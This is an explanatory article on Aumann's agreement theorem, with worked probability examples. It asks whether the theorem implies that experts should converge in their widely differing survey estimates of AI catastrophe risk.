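# Does Aumann's agreement theorem require experts to converge on AI risk?

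## What does the agreement theorem say?

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory about perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions. Such people cannot hold different probabilities for the same claim once those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers appear to disagree in just this way. Their probabilities of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty, and years of argument have not closed the gap. Some writers conclude that the experts ought to converge, or that something is wrong with them.

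### Credences and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A *prior* is the person's credence before taking a body of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is their credence afterward. Both terms are relative to the evidence, so this morning's posterior is the prior for whatever the person learns this afternoon.

Bayes' rule fixes the step from prior to posterior. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

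posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person starts with a 20% credence in a claim and sees evidence that is eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds become 1/4 × 8 = 2, a credence of about 67%. Someone who starts at 2% and sees the same evidence goes from odds of 1/49 to 8/49, a credence of about 14%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly and they are still far apart, which is why the theorem needs an assumption about priors.

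### The theorem and its conditions

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, then those posteriors are equal.

Two people have a *common prior* if they would hold the same credences given the same information. Their current credences may still differ widely, because one may have read papers that the other hasn't.

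A fact is *common knowledge* between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

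Publicly announcing something everyone already knows can let people learn something new. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows this with an old puzzle in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). In the smallest version he describes, two children both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. A teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, which both could already see, and asks whether they know the state of their own. Neither does. When the teacher asks again, both know. Each child reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen this and answered the first time. Without the announcement, the other child's failure to answer would not have been evidence.

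### Information as a way of dividing up possibilities

Aumann's model of what a person knows begins with a finite list of *states*, each a complete description of how things might be. A person's information divides this list into groups called cells, and economists call the division an *information partition*. The person learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell which state in that cell is the true one.

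This example, adapted from Annie Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), is small enough to follow in full. There are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and two people, A and B.

- A can tell apart {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}.
- B can tell apart {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}.

The event in dispute, {3,4}, is that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so A knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. One of these three is in the event, so A's credence is 1/3. B knows only that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of these four are in the event, so B's credence is 1/2.

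Before either of them speaks, A and B can each work out the other's probability for the event, so both know that they disagree. Every state that A thinks possible lies in B's cell {1,2,3,4}, so A knows that B's probability is 1/2. B cannot rule out state 4, in which A's cell would be {4,5,6}. But that cell, like A's actual one, has three states, one of which is in the event, so B knows that A's probability is 1/3 either way.

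This is consistent with the theorem because B cannot be sure that A knows B's number, so the numbers are not common knowledge. As far as B can tell, the state may be 4. In state 4, A would think state 5 possible, and in state 5, B would know only that the state is in {5,6,7,8} and would give the event a credence of zero.

Following such chains until they reach no new states shows what is common knowledge. Liang pictures an ant that can walk between any two states that share a cell in either partition. The states it can reach from the true one form the smallest set that the two people commonly know to contain the truth. Starting from 1, the ant reaches 2 and 3 through A's cell, 4 through B's, 5 and 6 through A's, 7 and 8 through B's, and 9 through A's. It can reach every state, so at the outset A and B have common knowledge only that the state is one of the nine.

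### Why the proof works

Let S be the set the ant can reach. The ant never stops halfway through a cell, so S consists of whole cells of A's partition, and it also consists of whole cells of B's.

Now suppose that A's posterior for the event, a number q, is common knowledge. Then A must arrive at q in every one of A's cells inside S. If some cell led to a different number, a chain of "A thinks it possible that B thinks it possible" would end in that cell, and q would not be common knowledge after all. Within each cell, by the definition of a posterior,

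P(event and cell) = q × P(cell)

Adding this up over all of A's cells in S gives

P(event and S) = q × P(S)

So q is the probability of the event given S. The same addition over B's cells shows that B's posterior is also the probability of the event given S, so the two posteriors are equal.

The proof relies on the common prior by using the same probability distribution, P, in both sums. If A and B had different priors, their probabilities given S could differ. The proof also relies on common knowledge, which ensures that A's probability is constant over S. In the nine-state example, A's probability is 1/3 in two cells but zero in {7,8,9}, so it is not constant over S and the argument does not apply.

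### How an exchange of numbers ends in agreement

The proof applies to people who already have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, and doesn't explain how they might get it. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they came across Aumann's paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. In 1982 the two economists published a model of how people might reach common knowledge. In it, two people take turns announcing their current credences, without giving reasons or showing evidence.

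In the nine-state example the conversation takes four announcements.

| Speaker | Credence announced | States it rules out for both | States still open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A | 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1/3 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

A first announces a probability of 1/3. A would have announced zero if the true state were 7, 8 or 9, so the announcement rules out those three states. B had already ruled them out, but now it is common knowledge that none of them is the true state.

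B replies with 1/2. States 7 and 8 have already been ruled out, so if B had held {5,6,7,8}, only {5,6} would remain and B would have said zero. The reply therefore rules out 5 and 6 too. A already knew that the state was 1, 2 or 3, so A learns nothing about it from the reply and keeps the same credence.

A then repeats 1/3, which changes B's credence. Until then, B could not tell whether A held {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. If A had held {4,5,6}, B's announcement of 1/2 would have let A rule out 5 and 6, conclude that the state was 4, and announce 1 instead of 1/3. B can therefore rule out 4, which leaves {1,2,3}, and B's credence falls to 1/3. B's announcement of 1/3 rules out no further states, and their shared credence is now common knowledge.

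The general argument works the same way. An announcement either splits one of the listener's cells, by removing states that would have produced a different number, or splits nothing. Cells that have split never rejoin, since these reasoners forget nothing, and a finite list of states allows only finitely many splits. When no announcement by either person can split any more cells, the posteriors are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) points out that two people who share a prior before an announcement still share one after it if both use Bayes' rule, so the common-prior assumption holds throughout. According to Liang, the process takes fewer steps than A and B have cells in total, and here they have six.

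For people who know a great deal, such a bound could be enormous. But approximate agreement takes far less communication. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two such people will probably agree to within a margin ε after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, where δ is the chance of failure they will accept. This number doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. Roughly, as long as they are likely to differ by more than ε, each message tends to shift somebody's estimate by about ε in a direction nobody could have predicted, and an estimate that must stay between 0 and 1 can make only a limited number of such shifts.

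Two people's estimates need not move steadily closer on the way to agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat different numbers for as many rounds as one likes and then agree all at once. Their later paper shows that *any* finite series of announcements could come from two rational people with a common prior, except that if one claims complete certainty, the other must agree immediately. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice, apparently in full agreement, and then both move to 3/4.

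Common knowledge in the usual sense hardly ever arises outside a model, because it has to reach everyone at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, observe that slight uncertainty about when messages arrive is enough to prevent it. On that definition, nothing new that people say in an online video meeting becomes common knowledge. But they also show that the posteriors in the 1982 exchange still become identical despite this uncertainty, and they propose a looser definition under which common knowledge does arise.

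The conclusion also weakens gradually when people are slightly unsure of each other's opinions. Suppose everyone is at least *p* confident of what the posteriors are, everyone is at least *p* confident that everyone is this confident, and so on. The posteriors then differ by at most 1 − *p*, a result of Monderer and Samet that Neeman refined, according to *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025). With *p* at 95%, the largest possible gap is five percentage points. A similar result holds for conversations. If each person approximately knows the other's posterior in the long run, the final posteriors are approximately equal, according to *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026). So the theorem does not depend on perfect certainty about what the other person thinks, although it still needs the infinite series of levels of belief.

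### What the theorem does not say

The theorem does not require two people who disagree to split the difference. In the nine-state example, A did not move at all and B moved all the way to A's position. Two people can even move past both of their starting points. An online review that shares the title of the 1982 paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her 90%, Benjamin infers that she saw heads. She may have seen the same flip as he did, but she may have seen the other one, so his credence rises to about 94%. Abigail's credence then rises to the same figure.

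In these examples, each person treats the other's number as evidence of what the other has seen, not as an offer in a negotiation. Aaronson imagines Bob, who gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice, who has heard this and still says 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, perhaps a little more or a little less, and not the 10% or 15% she might hope for if they were bargaining. If she expected a lower estimate, she would be expecting Bob's knowledge to count against her view on balance, and she should already have lowered her own. For the same reason, she cannot predict whether his estimate will be above or below hers. In ordinary arguments, opinions tend to move gradually towards each other, which does not fit this pattern.

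Agreement also doesn't imply accuracy. A and B settled on 1/3 for an event that was false. A shared prior can also be badly wrong. If two people both start with odds of one in a million for something true, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 will leave both at about one in a thousand.

People can even agree without sharing useful information. In another case from the review, two people each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the results match. Whatever they rolled, both assign a probability of 1/6, and this is common knowledge from the start, so exchanging credences tells them nothing new. If both rolled a six, either could make the other certain of a match by revealing the roll. Such cases are rare in a technical sense, since with slightly unequal odds on the dice, each person's credence would depend on their roll and reveal it. But they show that exchanging conclusions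 is not always as good as exchanging evidence.

Finally, the theorem does not identify why people continue to disagree. Their priors may differ, or their opinions may fall short of common knowledge at some level, as with A and B before they spoke. One of them may be updating badly, or may suspect that the other is. They may also just not have finished their conversation, which an outsider with only a record of the announcements could not rule out. The conditions themselves must also be common knowledge. As *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out, an argument that rational people start from a common prior does not establish that they know what it is. Two people may share a prior and update on it correctly, and still knowingly disagree, because these facts are not common knowledge between them.

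## How far apart are the experts on AI catastrophe?

The most recent careful figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, several hundred specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In the panel's ninth survey, or "wave", held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI catastrophe is. It defined this as an event directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths.

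In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave such an event a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow one it is still only a capable assistant. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the medians for the same event without assuming a pace of progress.

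| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Suppose two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, with nothing in between. If one thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their overall credences are 8.4% and 2.8%. These differ by a factor of three, even though the experts agree on how dangerous each scenario would be.

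The typical forecaster on the panel thinks AI will probably do serious harm on a smaller scale. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, gave 70%. Forecasters also disagree about how likely harm on that scale is to escalate to the death of a tenth of humanity. Some wrote that they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything so large could happen.

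### Who is on the panel

The panel began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from four communities: computer scientists who work on AI, economists, staff of AI companies, and policy specialists. The institute drew up lists of much-cited authors, leading firms and policy organisations, which came to about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people had completed at least one survey. It reweighted the answers so that the participants resembled the original lists in their observable characteristics. This left the main findings unchanged, but reweighting cannot correct for unobserved characteristics, such as how worried the people who declined to take part were.

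The institute also ties pay to accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. This is a good incentive on questions that resolve within a few years, but it can do little to improve a forecast about 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

Four years earlier the institute had put nearly the same question to a different group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some specializing in AI and others in dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally worked in teams that combined the two groups. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

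At the end, the median AI expert gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 2.13%, Rose Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. In odds, the two groups were about six times apart on catastrophe and eight times apart on extinction. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of six would raise the median superforecaster's estimate of catastrophe to about the median expert's.

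The ratio between the two groups' medians is larger for earlier dates. For extinction by 2050, the median was 1.1% among AI experts and 0.03% among superforecasters, a factor of nearly 40. For extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a factor of 200. Estimates varied much more within each group. Most of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 lay between one in a thousand and near certainty, and the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

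The tournament's 12% and the panel's 5% do not show that AI experts have become less worried. That would require asking the same experts twice, and the two studies asked different people. Among the tournament's experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The panel includes many economists and policy staff who were not recruited for an interest in existential risk. The tournament's participants had also debated for months, while the median panel expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The forecasts also come from different periods in AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 31 October 2022 as the last day for changes to the tournament forecasts, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

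### What individuals have said

Public statements span a much wider range than the medians. In 2024 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance that AI will destroy humanity within a century above 99%. The philosopher David Thorstad, pressed for a number in 2021, gave 0.00002% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, declined to give a precise figure but said that AI was less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. Common estimates of the asteroid risk would put that below about one in a million this century. Taken at face value, Yampolskiy's odds are about 500 million times Thorstad's. Their estimates cover slightly different events and dates, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

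Several researchers at leading AI companies stand between these extremes, though well above the panel's median. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans within a decade. Harford (2026) quotes the post in *The problem with P(doom)* as a sign that such numbers have gone mainstream. The same month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Other prominent people avoid numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nobody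 can say how far that is from Hubinger's estimate, because Christiano is talking about a different event and "meaningful" could mean almost any probability.

### Different questions, different answers

Such estimates are usually called "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", and people use the term for anything from human extinction to a badly disappointing future. For instance, the institute cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a 25% chance of human extinction. But in September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which includes many outcomes besides extinction.

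Surveys vary in the same way, so it is worth checking the respondents, outcomes and deadlines in these five results before comparing their percentages.

| Respondents | Year | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% |
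| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

The two medians of 5% don't necessarily show agreement, because one is for mass death by a fixed date and the other is for extinction or a permanent loss of power at any time. The summit's 25% comes from 59 people, most of whom work on existential risk and probably wouldn't if they thought it negligible.

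Estimates are much higher when "catastrophe" includes less severe harm. In a study reported in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), respondents gave a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic within five years, such as causing a million deaths. A million deaths is less than a hundredth of what the panel's definition requires, so a person could consistently give 20% to the study's event and 0.3% to the panel's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks, including inequality and environmental harm, and the experts put the likelihood of "catastrophic harm" above 5% for every one.

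Forecasters can interpret even a precise definition differently. Some on the panel argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks. Two people who expect the same future, such as a war in which AI systems play some part, could therefore give different probabilities of an *AI* catastrophe.

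The form of the question also affects the answers, sometimes enormously. When the institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was one in 15 million. Experts are probably less susceptible to this, but they are not immune. Respondents to the 2023 survey of published AI researchers gave dates decades apart for AI that could do every human task and AI that could do every human occupation, though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in that survey. He told Scientific American, in its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective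 of people who already believed in existential risk.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. The team reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% put existential risk first. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought that AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse. These answers do not contradict the 5% median from the year before, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

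Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents to the newest survey of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests widespread unease, but it doesn't show how likely the respondents think catastrophe is. A person who gives catastrophe a 1% chance may well think that reason enough to slow down.

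### A percentage of people, or a probability?

The panel's first report originally stated, incorrectly, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked the experts to predict what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of the progress made.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress 23% likely. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, 20% will say "rapid" anyway. The expert's best prediction of the share is then

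0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So an answer of 36% could come from someone whose credence in rapid progress is 23%, and an answer of 23% from someone whose credence is far lower. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so the answers are hard to interpret even now that the institute has corrected the wording. The institute defended asking about other panellists on the grounds that it can score such a prediction in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also said the error did not greatly affect the main findings, which seems fair because it concerned one question out of 18.

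### How much of the disagreement is real?

Much of the disagreement remains after these corrections. Extinction within a few years also counts as a catastrophe under the panel's definition, so Hubinger, who gives extinction more than 10% within a decade, must give catastrophe at least as much. The panel's median for catastrophe by 2050 is only 2%. Hubinger and the median panellist therefore disagree by a factor of at least five in odds, and the differences between their questions make the gap look smaller than it is. In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability that AI would kill everyone by 2100 (3%) was higher than the superforecasters' median probability that it would kill a tenth of humanity (2.13%).

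Murphy and colleagues measured disagreement on the panel more generally. Across the questions in the first three waves that let forecasters express their uncertainty, differences between forecasters made up 51% of the total variation, and forecasters' own uncertainty made up the other 49%. This nearly even split means that experts typically differ from the group's average by about as much as they expect their own forecasts to be off. For example, if two experts forecast the percentage of work hours that AI will assist, one might expect 10 and the other 20, each with a standard deviation of 5. Each forecast then has a variance of 25, and because each estimate is 5 away from their average of 15, the disagreement adds another 25.

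The experts disagree widely on some questions. A quarter of them expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant, so profession explains little of the disagreement.

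But none of those questions was about catastrophe, and the 51% does not carry over to it. For a rare yes-or-no event, nearly all the variation lies in whether the event happens. If half of a panel gave the event a 12% chance and the other half gave it 2%, the same calculation would attribute only about 4% of the variation to disagreement, even though the two halves' odds would differ by a factor of more than six.

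### Disagreement between strangers

The panellists answer separately. An economist who writes 1% does not know that a computer scientist is writing 30%, and so has had no chance to ask what the other might have seen. The institute lets participants compare their forecasts with other people's once it reports the results. But participants who see where they fall in the distribution still don't know that a particular, well-informed person has considered their figure and continues to reject it.

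Aumann's theorem concerns people whose credences are common knowledge between them. Even two ideal reasoners with a common prior would answer a survey like this one differently if they had read different things beforehand.

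## Does the theorem give real experts a reason to converge?

Some experts on AI risk have argued in public, read each other's replies, and know roughly what each other's estimates are. The cryptographer Hal Finney, who wrote often about Aumann's theorem, called this a *two-way disagreement*, in which people interact and still fail to agree. In a *one-way disagreement*, someone reads or hears a claim that seems wrong and has to decide what to make of it. Finney pointed out that the theorem does not apply to one-way disagreements, and that nobody could accept everything they read.

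The forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have one-way disagreements at most, so an argument for convergence has to start with people like the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated for years whether AI might improve itself explosively.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. If two people have a common prior, update by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of their credences in a claim, those credences are equal. (*Mathematics*: Aumann's theorem.)
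2. Honest truth-seekers with the same information ought to hold the same credences, and they ought to update by Bayes' rule. (*An added norm.*)
3. Two experts have different credences in AI catastrophe, and this is common knowledge between them. (*A claim of fact.*)
4. So at least one of them is not reasoning as a truth-seeker should. (*Logic*, from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. A person in such a dispute who has no independent reason to blame the other should move toward the other's credence. (*A second added norm.*)
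6. Neither expert has an independent reason of this kind. (*A claim of fact.*)
7. So each ought to move toward the other. (*Logic*, from 5 and 6.)

Only step 1 is a theorem. Someone can accept it and still avoid the conclusion by denying step 2, 3, 5 or 6. There is also a gap between steps 4 and 7, because step 4 can be true even if one of the experts is reasoning perfectly, and that expert has no obvious duty to change their view.

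### From ideal reasoners to people

Step 2 needs a reason to hold ordinary people to a standard that comes from a model of perfect ones. The best-known attempt to give such a reason is *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004). They call a disagreement honest when the two sides respect each other's relevant abilities and each accepts that the other's stated opinion is their best estimate of the truth. In their view, the theorem rests on the simple idea that you might be wrong and other people may know things you don't, and this idea survives when most of the theorem's assumptions are relaxed.

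In their example, John and Mary both see a car speed away. John's first impression is of an old tan Ford and Mary's is of a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to favour her own impression just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, she can give her impression more weight, but then so should John. If they disagree about whose eyesight is better, they can pool their evidence on that too, such as which of them wears glasses.

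John and Mary need not be fully rational. Cowen and Hanson compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive, who treats the employees' reports as data and corrects for their biases. Two such companies would not knowingly issue conflicting statements. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) extended the result to people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. If they agree that their estimates meet some easily checked consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also knowingly disagree about an average error. That average is the same in every state of the world, so private information about the world cannot explain why they differ over it, and they are in effect disagreeing about who reasons worse.

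Cowen and Hanson could not relax the assumption of a common prior. They accept that people with different priors can disagree indefinitely, and that theorists dispute which differences in priors are rational. So they ask an easier question, whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people fail to meet those standards. People object when judges hear cases in which they have an interest, or when a school administrator favours his own son for an award. Yet most people believe, on little evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey the paper cites, 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Such self-regard, combined with random influences on first impressions, could keep people disagreeing about almost anything.

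Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, mostly because people deceive themselves rather than lie. They roughly estimate that if one in 10,000 of the world's two million academics were an honest truth-seeker who met these standards, and each academic had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs of academics should have stopped having dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pair, except possibly in some "cult-like or fan-like relationships".

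This is evidence about people in general, and a particular pair of AI researchers may be exceptions. The paper also doesn't get as far as step 7. Nobody can agree with everyone when other people disagree among themselves, and there are many ways to define a middle position. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagreeing only with people who show them more strongly than you do. But they warn that self-deceivers would pick whichever signs flattered them, and they admit they have "no general recipe".

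### How the theorem became a norm

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog on human bias that began in 2006, where the theorem was popular early on. In *Agreeing to Agree*, Finney called it probably the most interesting and challenging result in the field. He wrote that it obviously fails to describe how people behave, so he was more interested in what it implies about how they should think. He noticed that readers who cheerfully admitted to overconfidence in general would look for loopholes when they learned of this result. The theorem had made him less committed to his own positions. When he still disagreed with someone, he now recognised that he had to regard that person as irrational and biased.

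Users of LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of the blog in 2009, took up the idea. Contributors to its wiki wrote that, outside prediction markets, people can probably only approximate this sort of agreement through careful deliberation, and that encouraging this should be a key goal of the site. Aaronson wrote his 2015 account of the theorem as a talk for high-school students at a summer programme on applied rationality.

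Explicit attempts to apply the theorem to AI risk are harder to find. The LessWrong post *What is a disagreement you have around AI safety?* describes one. Its author had been talking to someone who wanted to use the theorem to reduce disagreements about AI safety, and the two tried to work out why this fails when, in the author's opinion, the theorem applies robustly in many other contexts. The author then asked readers for examples of such disagreements to investigate.

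### Should people imitate agreement?

In his December 2006 post *The Modesty Argument*, Yudkowsky attacked steps 5 to 7. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Modesty argument*, he was responding to the argument that rational agents with common knowledge of a disagreement about a simple fact should each keep adjusting their estimates toward the other's until they agree.

Ideal reasoners agree because each responds correctly to evidence, and they have no separate urge to agree. Yudkowsky doubted that people could repair their reasoning by copying the surface features of ideal reasoning and adding such an urge. If two clocks show different times and one is right, setting both to the average makes them match but leaves both wrong.

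One of Yudkowsky's examples was George, a Verizon phone customer who insisted that 0.002 dollars is not the same as 0.002 cents. Five levels of customer support told him he was wrong. *Timeless Modesty?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky conceded that George and the support staff would have improved their average score by averaging their probabilities. Each person's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true.

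Suppose one person gives a true claim 90% and another gives it 10%. Their log scores are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30, which average about −1.20. If both switch to 50%, each scores about −0.69. The average improves, but the person who said 90% does worse. Someone who is equally likely to be either person should therefore want to average, but George had no reason to, because he could do the arithmetic.

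Hanson replied in the comments that the mere impression of being in George's position is a very unreliable guide. He suspected that Verizon is usually right when customers dispute its bills, and that people had heard of George because his case was unusual. He also argued that one can fault a disagreement without knowing how to resolve it. If someone gives a claim 30% and its negation 90%, they have made a mistake, since the two should add to 100%. Scaling them down to 25% and 75% would be a reasonable repair, even if those are not the best figures.

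This is a good defence of step 4 but a weaker one of step 7. If the 30% was correct and the 90% was the mistake, scaling both figures makes the 30% less accurate. It matters a lot whether an expert has evidence that is independent of the dispute. Another commenter suggested that George could have relied on his mathematics test scores. Experts on AI catastrophe have no sum to check, and a good record on short-run forecasts is only indirect evidence about who is right about the year 2100.

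Modesty also causes problems for bystanders. In *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, Finney retells a joke about a village rabbi who tells each of two quarrelling neighbours, "You're right." When his wife objects that they can't both be right, he tells her that she is right too. An outsider who expects a concerned researcher to win them over on Monday and a sceptical one to do so on Tuesday is in much the same position. Hanson showed in *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002) that such expectations are irrational.

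Finney concluded that the theorem offers little guidance in a world full of disagreement. He noted that two honest, rational people can reasonably go on disagreeing if each doubts that the other is honest and rational. A third person, an "honest broker", might help. If both people trusted the broker, and the broker trusted them, each would come to agree with the broker and therefore with the other.

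### How much must they know about each other?

Step 3 requires common knowledge. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai considers this a much stricter condition than it sounds. The most obvious way to meet it is for two people to tell each other all their relevant information. If they have a common prior, they will then agree because they know the same things, and we don't need Aumann's theorem to explain their agreement.

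The alternative is to exchange credences, as A and B did in the nine-state example. But B could rule out state 4 only by knowing exactly which states A could tell apart, and that A knew the same about B. Dai finds it wildly implausible that two humans could communicate everything they know in this way, except in very simple situations. A single error would ruin every later inference. So two honest people with a common prior may keep disagreeing because they would have to exchange an impractical amount of information to reach agreement.

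An example in Aumann's original paper shows how much can be hidden behind a number. Two people toss the same coin in private, and neither knows how many tosses the other has made. Both begin by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, which means that after some tosses they should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2)

The first person sees three heads in four tosses and says 2/3. The second says 1/3, and may have seen one toss that landed tails, four tosses with one head, or seven with two. If it was one toss, together they have seen three heads in five tosses, and both should say 4/7, or about 57%. If it was four, they should say 50%, and if it was seven, about 46%. An expert on AI who hears a colleague say "2%" is in a worse position, since the figure might be based on a weekend's reading or on ten years of research.

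Aumann answers that a full description of a state can include how each person gets their information. People can then be uncertain about the number of tosses too, and repeated exchanges of credences will still end in agreement. This works, but the common prior must now also cover all the ways each person might have learned things, which is a lot to expect of, say, an economist and a machine learning researcher.

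Aaronson proved that two people can reach agreement in few messages, however much they know, which answers part of Dai's objection. But they still have to calculate what messages to send. Aaronson found a procedure for this, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), where ε is the margin within which they must agree and δ is the chance of failure. If both are 10%, that expression equals a billion. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

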